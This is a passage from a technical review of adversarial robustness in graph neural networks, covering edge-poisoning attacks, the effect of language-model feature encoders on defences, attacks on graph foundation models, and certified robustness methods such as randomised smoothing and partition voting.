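Lei and colleagues' link-poisoning test gives the clearest answer because its attack chooses edges by labels and degrees, not features. Changing the encoder therefore changes the defence but not the attack. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the attack, with bag-of-words features and with RoBERTa embeddings. History is a network of books. Cosine-GCN deletes links between nodes with low cosine similarity. The paper states a budget of 30% of the edges, but labels the results tables for these models 20%.

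| Model | Cora, words | Cora, RoBERTa | History, words | History, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.2 → 64.6 | 84.0 → 69.6 | 80.1 → 64.4 | 83.6 → 68.5 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 80.6 → 61.2 | 83.5 → 69.8 | 78.4 → 63.4 | 83.2 → 63.0 |
| Cosine-GCN | 79.5 → 65.1 | 83.3 → 79.9 | 78.3 → 70.1 | 83.8 → 83.5 |
| GNNGuard | 80.3 → 65.7 | 83.2 → 79.9 | 79.5 → 69.4 | 83.9 → 83.5 |

With bag-of-words features, the two cosine filters barely beat the GCN on Cora. With RoBERTa features, they beat it by ten points, and on History they lose almost nothing. Such filters therefore ranked low in older comparisons partly because the features were poor. Jaccard-GCN doesn't benefit in the same way, probably because its similarity measure was designed for lists of words.

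In the same experiment, EvenNet, a GNN that uses only neighbours an even number of steps away, had the best average rank with RoBERTa. On Instagram, a network with two classes, its accuracy rose from 67% to 81% after the attack. The attack adds links between nodes of different classes, so with only two classes, nodes two steps apart along these links share a class. This in effect added label information to the graph. EvenNet's rank therefore overstates its resistance to attacks that leave no such pattern.

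Measured accuracy under attack also depends on which text encoder the attacker uses. In the evasion tests, the attacker used bag-of-words features, and a GCN on Cora scored 66.1% with the same features and 73.3% with RoBERTa. When the attacker also used RoBERTa, the GCN's accuracy was 69.4%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the mismatch. With MiniLM, another language model, on both sides, accuracy was 63.0%, below the 66.1% for bag-of-words. RUNG kept its gain when the attacker also used RoBERTa, scoring 84.3%, compared with 78.0% when both sides used bag-of-words features.

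A mismatch between the attacker's encoder and the defender's can matter even more for attacks that swap individual words. Lei and colleagues attacked a GCN with MiniLM embeddings using TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. On Cora, the attacked GCN's accuracy was 57% when the defender used MiniLM and 87% when the defender used RoBERTa. A threat model for a text-attributed graph should therefore state whether the attacker knows the encoder, in addition to the seven items listed earlier.

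Better features don't remove the basic weakness of similarity filters. Lei and colleagues also restricted PGD to pairs of nodes whose similarity exceeded a chosen threshold. The attack harmed GNNGuard most when this threshold was close to the filter's own. On Cora and WikiCS, the restriction made the attack less effective against other defences, so an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use risks choosing the wrong edges. On Pubmed, however, linked papers have similar embeddings whether or not they share a class, and the attack worked well against all the models with a threshold of 0.5.

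Ma, Wang and Yan also tested a cosine filter on language-model embeddings. On Pubmed, after Metattack, the filter raised the accuracy of a GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2%, slightly above the 93.1% on the clean graph. On Cora, the filter made no real difference (78.0% without it and 77.9% with it). None of these attacks was adaptive.

In their tests without the filter, a GCN under Metattack scored 71.3% with TAPE and 51.0% with word-based features on a set of computer science papers from 2023 or later. But 17 points of that 20-point lead already existed on the clean graph, so better features improved accuracy much more than they improved resistance to the attack. Not every language model helped. On Pubmed, the GCN was slightly less accurate under attack with LLaMA-2 embeddings than with word-based features. Every target in the targeted tests had more than ten links, so the results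 provide little evidence about new accounts with few links.

### Attacking a shared representation

Graph foundation models may have a weakness that ordinary GNNs lack. If a model passes every graph through the same representation, an attack developed on one graph might also work on another. Kumar and Mishra (2026) tested this on six public models in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*. The attacker acts only after training. Most of the attacks use the model's gradients, but some use a surrogate or only the model's output scores.

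The table shows attack success, the fraction of the original accuracy that the model loses. AnyGraph predicts links, so its figures replace accuracy with a measure of how many true links it finds.

| Model | What the attacker edits | Average over graphs | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 0.32 | 0.69 |
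| AnyGraph | Links | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| OpenGraph | Links | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The sixth model, GFT, is missing because Kumar and Mishra attacked it only by altering its internal representation, which an outsider can't do.

OFA and ZeroG classify a node by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a short description of each class, so changing a few words in one description affects the score of every node. But the platform normally writes these descriptions, so the attacker would need access to its settings. The attack on GraphAny is also hard to carry out. Even the version that needs the fewest changes halves accuracy by altering about four features per node across the graph, while someone with 20 bot accounts controls only 20 nodes. For ZeroG, the attack had no success on two social networks according to the main text, but broke the model on both according to the supplement.

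The evidence that attacks carry over between graphs is weak. Kumar and Mishra computed a single change to the text embeddings on Cora and applied it to Pubmed. An unrestricted change had a success of 0.76 on Cora but only 0.06 on Pubmed, no better than a random change. Restricting the change to 16 directions that the graphs share lowered its success on Cora to 0.51 and raised it on Pubmed to 0.22. The experiment tested transfer between two citation networks, not between tasks, and the attacker had to alter embeddings directly instead of writing text.

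The shared representation also wasn't generally more fragile than an ordinary GNN's. GraphAny and AnyGraph collapsed when the change to the representation was about 0.6 times the size of the representation, much like a plain GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT. But OpenGraph, which like SVD-GCN represents a graph by the strongest patterns in its adjacency matrix, collapsed at only 0.12. When the attacks changed links instead, Metattack and PGD computed on an ordinary GCN harmed OpenGraph more than the attack designed for it.

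None of the defences Kumar and Mishra tried worked well. Rescaling GraphAny's representation to a standard range reduced attack success from 0.38 to 0.11, but an attacker who accounted for the rescaling raised it back to 0.39. Adding random noise left attack success at 0.31 against an informed attacker. On GFT, noise made the attack more successful even when the attacker did not account for it. Cleaning OpenGraph's input with a low-rank approximation lowered clean accuracy from 61% to 42%.

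Detecting attacked inputs worked better. Kumar and Mishra measured how far each input's representation lay from those of clean inputs. The AUC, which is the probability that an attacked input looks more suspicious than a clean one (0.5 is chance), was 1.00 for GraphAny and GFT. When the attacker tried to avoid detection, the AUC for GraphAny fell to 0.74, but attack success also fell, from 0.37 to 0.12.

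For ZeroG, the detector's AUC was 0.66 against the ordinary attack and 0.92 against the attack meant to avoid detection. An informed attacker would use the ordinary attack, so 0.66 is the more relevant figure. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, the detector caught only 8% of the attacked ones.

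## Guarantees that hold for every attack within a budget

A defence that survives every published attack may still fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a model's prediction for a node, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and certificates typically give a lower bound. Suppose an attack that changes three links flips 40% of a model's predictions, and a certificate for three links covers 35% of the predictions. The share that would survive the best possible three-link attack is then between 35% and 60%.

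An exact certificate determines whether any attack within a given budget can change a model's prediction. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines the problem for a trained GNN. The user lists the pairs of nodes whose links may change, called fragile edges, and sets budgets for changes to links and node attributes. The model is robust at a node only if it predicts the same class on every graph that these rules allow. Checking this takes so much computation that *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for exact methods at graphs about the size of Citeseer. Larger graphs need incomplete certificates, which may fail to certify a robust prediction.

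### Voting over randomly altered graphs

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, applied a method called randomised smoothing to GNNs:

1. Make many copies of the graph, each with random changes.
2. Classify the target node in every copy with the same GNN.
3. Output the class that wins the most votes.
4. Calculate how far r changed edges could shift the vote, and certify the prediction if the winner would still win.

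The calculation uses only the votes, so it works for any GNN. But the random changes have to suit a sparse graph. Flipping 1% of all node pairs in Cora-ML would give each node about 28 random links, whereas the average node has six. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use one probability for deleting existing edges and a much smaller one for adding missing edges.

In the simplest case, the defender only deletes edges, each with probability p. Suppose the attacker has added r edges. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains is an ordinary noisy copy of the clean graph. The same argument works for edges that the attacker deleted, because the noise removes those from the clean graph's copies with probability $p^r$ too. The share of votes for any class c can therefore change by at most

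$$|\,p_c(G') - p_c(G)\,| \le 1 - p^r,$$

where G is the clean graph and G′ the attacked one. With p = 0.9 and r = 3, the limit is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271. A class with more than 77.1% of the vote keeps more than half of it after any three changes.

This simple bound is stricter than necessary. If the attacker adds three edges, the winning class keeps at least 72.9% of its original votes, so an original share of 68.6% (0.5/0.729) is enough to guarantee it a majority. For three deleted edges, the exact solution by Bojchevski and colleagues requires 63.6%.

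The figure for deletions is also useful when an attacker may already have added links, since a platform often has only the current graph. If deleting up to three edges would not change the vote, then up to three false links cannot have changed it either.

### The price of a larger budget

If an attacker adds $r$ edges, the winner's guaranteed share of the vote is at most $p^r$, even if the original vote was unanimous. With $p = 0.9$, this bound falls below one half at the seventh edge, so no prediction can be certified against more than six added edges. The attacker in the bot detector's threat model may change 60 edges. Certifying against 60 added edges would require $p$ to exceed 0.988, which would leave each copy with little more than 1% of the real edges.

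Deleting so many links lowers accuracy because the model loses the information in them. Even at p = 0.9, a node with five links loses all of them in 59% of the copies, and the GNN then has to classify the node from its own features alone. Bojchevski and colleagues found that accuracy on Cora-ML fell as they increased the noise on links. Noise on the words in each paper lowered accuracy by at most 2%, and in some cases improved it.

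Certificates for words were also stronger. When the noise deleted each word with probability 0.8 and added each missing word with probability 0.01, the average prediction was certified against about 13 deleted words or five added ones. Earlier methods that ignored sparsity certified predictions against about two deletions or two additions. Added links were the hardest changes to certify.

Sampling error also makes predictions harder to certify, because the defender cannot classify every possible copy and has to estimate the vote from a sample. If a class wins 70% of 1,000 copies, the lower 99% confidence limit for its true share is below 67%, short of the 68.6% threshold. With a million copies, the limit rises to 69.9% and the prediction can be certified. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. Certifying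 a node took about half a second on Cora-ML.

### Exact certificates for false labels

The smoothing described above covers evasion. A poisoning certificate must account for retraining on every dataset the attacker could produce. Sabanayagam and colleagues do this for label flipping, in which the attacker changes the class labels of some training nodes.

They rely on a mathematical result about very wide networks. As the number of units in each layer grows without limit, training with a certain loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares each new node with the labelled ones. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the worst case for a target node t is

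$$\min_{y',\,w}\ s_t\sum_{i\in V_L} w_i\,y'_i\,K(t,i).$$

Here $s_t$ is the class, +1 or −1, that the model predicts for t after training on the true labels. $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y'_i$ are their labels after the attack, and $K(t,i)$ is the network's measure of similarity between nodes t and i. The weights $w_i$ must be those that training on the flipped labels would produce. Replacing the training with equations that describe the trained classifier allows standard optimisation software to find the exact minimum. If the minimum is above zero, no permitted set of flips changes the prediction.

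The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for wide finite ones. The computation grows quickly with the number of labels, so most tests used ten per class. With 20 labels on a two-class part of Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows one flipped label. At that budget, 79.1% of nodes were both correctly classified and certified for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP, which ignores the links. With four flipped labels, no prediction could be certified for any model.

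In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each target. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy must choose one set of flips for all nodes, and a collective certificate counts how many predictions stay unchanged under the worst such set. For a GCN, the share of safe predictions was 86.4% with one flip, 55.6% with two, 46.8% with three and more than 40% with four.

The MLP did worst under small budgets in both kinds of test. Using edges exposes a GNN to false ones but also helps it withstand false labels.

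In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) apply the same theory to false features. The attacker may change the features of a given share of nodes, each by a limited amount, and the defender knows that certain other nodes are clean. For backdoors, the attacker may also change the target's features when the model is in use. The certificate is incomplete because it replaces the exact effect of the changes on K with upper and lower bounds. It does not cover changed links.

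### Splitting the training data

A method from image classification avoids the assumption of infinite width. The defender splits the training labels into k parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. One false label affects only one model, which can at most move its vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction is safe, apart from a rule for ties, against

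$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed labels. With 80 models and a vote of 50 to 19, for example, the limit is 15. It can never exceed k/2. The defender can split the edges in the same way to certify against false links.

On graphs, the parts soon become too small to learn from. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, split Cora-ML's 843 training labels among 80 models, which left each model about ten labels for seven classes. The models' vote was right for only about 40% of nodes, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. They then enlarged each part separately, so that a false label or edge still affected only one model. To add labels, they spread the known classes along the edges, trained a GNN on the result and kept its most confident predictions. To add edges, they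 connected nodes that a first model confidently assigned to the same class. Accuracy typically rose to 70–80%.

On a two-class version of Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues certified 66.5% of nodes as correct when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, and 36.2% at 10%. The exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues reached 68.7% and 32.6%. The 66.5% figure varied by 17.8 points between runs, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is stronger. Splitting has a clearer advantage in scale, since the label certificate also ran on ogbn-arxiv.

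To be useful, a certificate against false links has to guarantee higher accuracy than an MLP, which ignores links and so is unaffected by false ones. Gosch and colleagues' MLP reached 74.0% accuracy on Cora-ML and 73.1% on Pubmed, while their method had a clean accuracy of around 76% in a comparison of three GNN types. The guarantee is therefore useful only within a range of two or three percentage points. On Citeseer, the MLP reached 70.4% and an ordinary GCN 67.5%, so dropping the links would have improved accuracy and given complete protection against false links. PGNNCert, an earlier certificate based on splitting, stayed below the MLP's accuracy on every graph Gosch and colleagues tested.

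The added labels and edges also rely on homophily. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. It would probably fail on a heterophilous payment network.

### Injected nodes

Smoothing can cover injected nodes if the defender randomly deletes nodes as well as edges, as in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023). *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a collective certificate for evasion. It covers an attacker who adds a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and any features.

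To allow for any features, the proof assumes that a single message from a false node is enough to change the prediction in a noisy copy. If the noise deletes edges with probability $p_e$ and nodes with probability $p_n$, a message survives one step with probability $q = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. For a two-layer GNN, the chance that any message reaches the target is at most

$$1 - (1-q)^{a}(1-q^2)^{b},$$

where a is the number of direct links from false nodes and b the number of two-step paths. The prediction is safe if this chance is less than half the winner's lead over the runner-up. With both deletion probabilities at 0.7, q is 0.09. Three false accounts linked directly to the target, with no two-step paths, then have at most a 24.6% chance of reaching it, so the winner needs a lead of more than 49.3 percentage points.

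On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, certifying each node separately covered 0.0% of predictions, while the collective certificate covered 81.2%. The collective certificate achieves higher coverage because it requires the attacker to use the same set of injected nodes against all targets. It limits how many predictions can change but doesn't identify which ones, so it offers little protection to a platform whose attacker cares about one particular account.

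### Bounds on average robustness

Some theoretical results bound how much a GNN's output changes on average over the graphs near the original. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add random noise inside the model. For a two-layer GCN and changes to the links of size ε, they bound the average change in output by

$$\gamma = \frac{2\,\big(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|X\|\,\epsilon\big)^2}{\beta},$$

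where β is the variance of the noise. Large weights raise the bound and more noise lowers it.

Average robustness does not generally guarantee worst-case robustness, although Ennadir and colleagues state that it does. If 99 of 100 nearby graphs leave the output unchanged and one changes it by 1, the average change is only 0.01. Their formula may still hold for every graph, since it depends only on the size of the change to the graph, but it is very loose. Flipping one edge is a change of size 1. If both weight matrices have norm 1 and the features have norm 10, keeping γ below 0.1 for that change requires a noise variance of 2,000, which would overwhelm the features.

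For attacks on features, Abbahaddou links expected robustness to orthonormal weight matrices, which cannot lengthen the vectors they multiply and so cannot amplify an attacker's changes to the features. The GCORN model enforces orthonormality during training. This reduces the average harm from attacks but does not guarantee that any particular node's predicted class will stay the same.

### Certified budgets and successful attacks

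The table lists certified budgets beside attack results. The attacks targeted models other than the certified ones, usually undefended models, so the two columns do not contradict each other. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite the label attack from earlier work. Ngo and colleagues measured the one-link attacks, and Tao and colleagues measured the attack that injects a single node.

| What the attacker changes | Certified | What attacks achieved |
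|---|---|---|
| Training labels, two-class Cora-ML | 66.5% of nodes at 5% of labels, 36.2% at 10% (2026) | One flip lowered a GCN's accuracy by over 17% on a small version of Cora-ML |
| Training links, Cora-ML | At most 400 changes, or 5% of links, if 800 models vote unanimously (2026) | Changing 2.5% of links reduced SVD-GCN to 24% accuracy or less |
| Links after training | At most six additions with p = 0.9 | One changed link flipped 26–32% of a GCN's targets on Cora |
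| New nodes after training, Citeseer | 81.2% of predictions, with 5% more nodes (2024) | One new node with one link raised a GAT's error rate from 21% to 36% |

For training links, certifying a node against changes to 2.5% of Cora-ML's edges (about 200) requires a lead of 400 votes among the 800 models. Gosch and colleagues also attacked these models with changes computed on a GCN, which did little harm, but they acknowledge that the attack was not adaptive. Nobody has yet designed an adaptive attack on such a vote, so the true robustness could be anywhere between the certificate and the robustness measured under the GCN-based attack.

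A certificate covers only the attacks in its threat model. A prediction that is safe against three false links may flip after a fourth, or after one new account with unusual features. The split into parts also assumes clean features, because the defender uses them to decide which model receives each label or edge. An attacker who edits the profile of a well-connected account could move its links to different models and affect many votes at once. Certified shares also include wrong predictions, unless the figures count only correct ones. For example, a bot that the detector misclassifies as human can have a certified label of "human".
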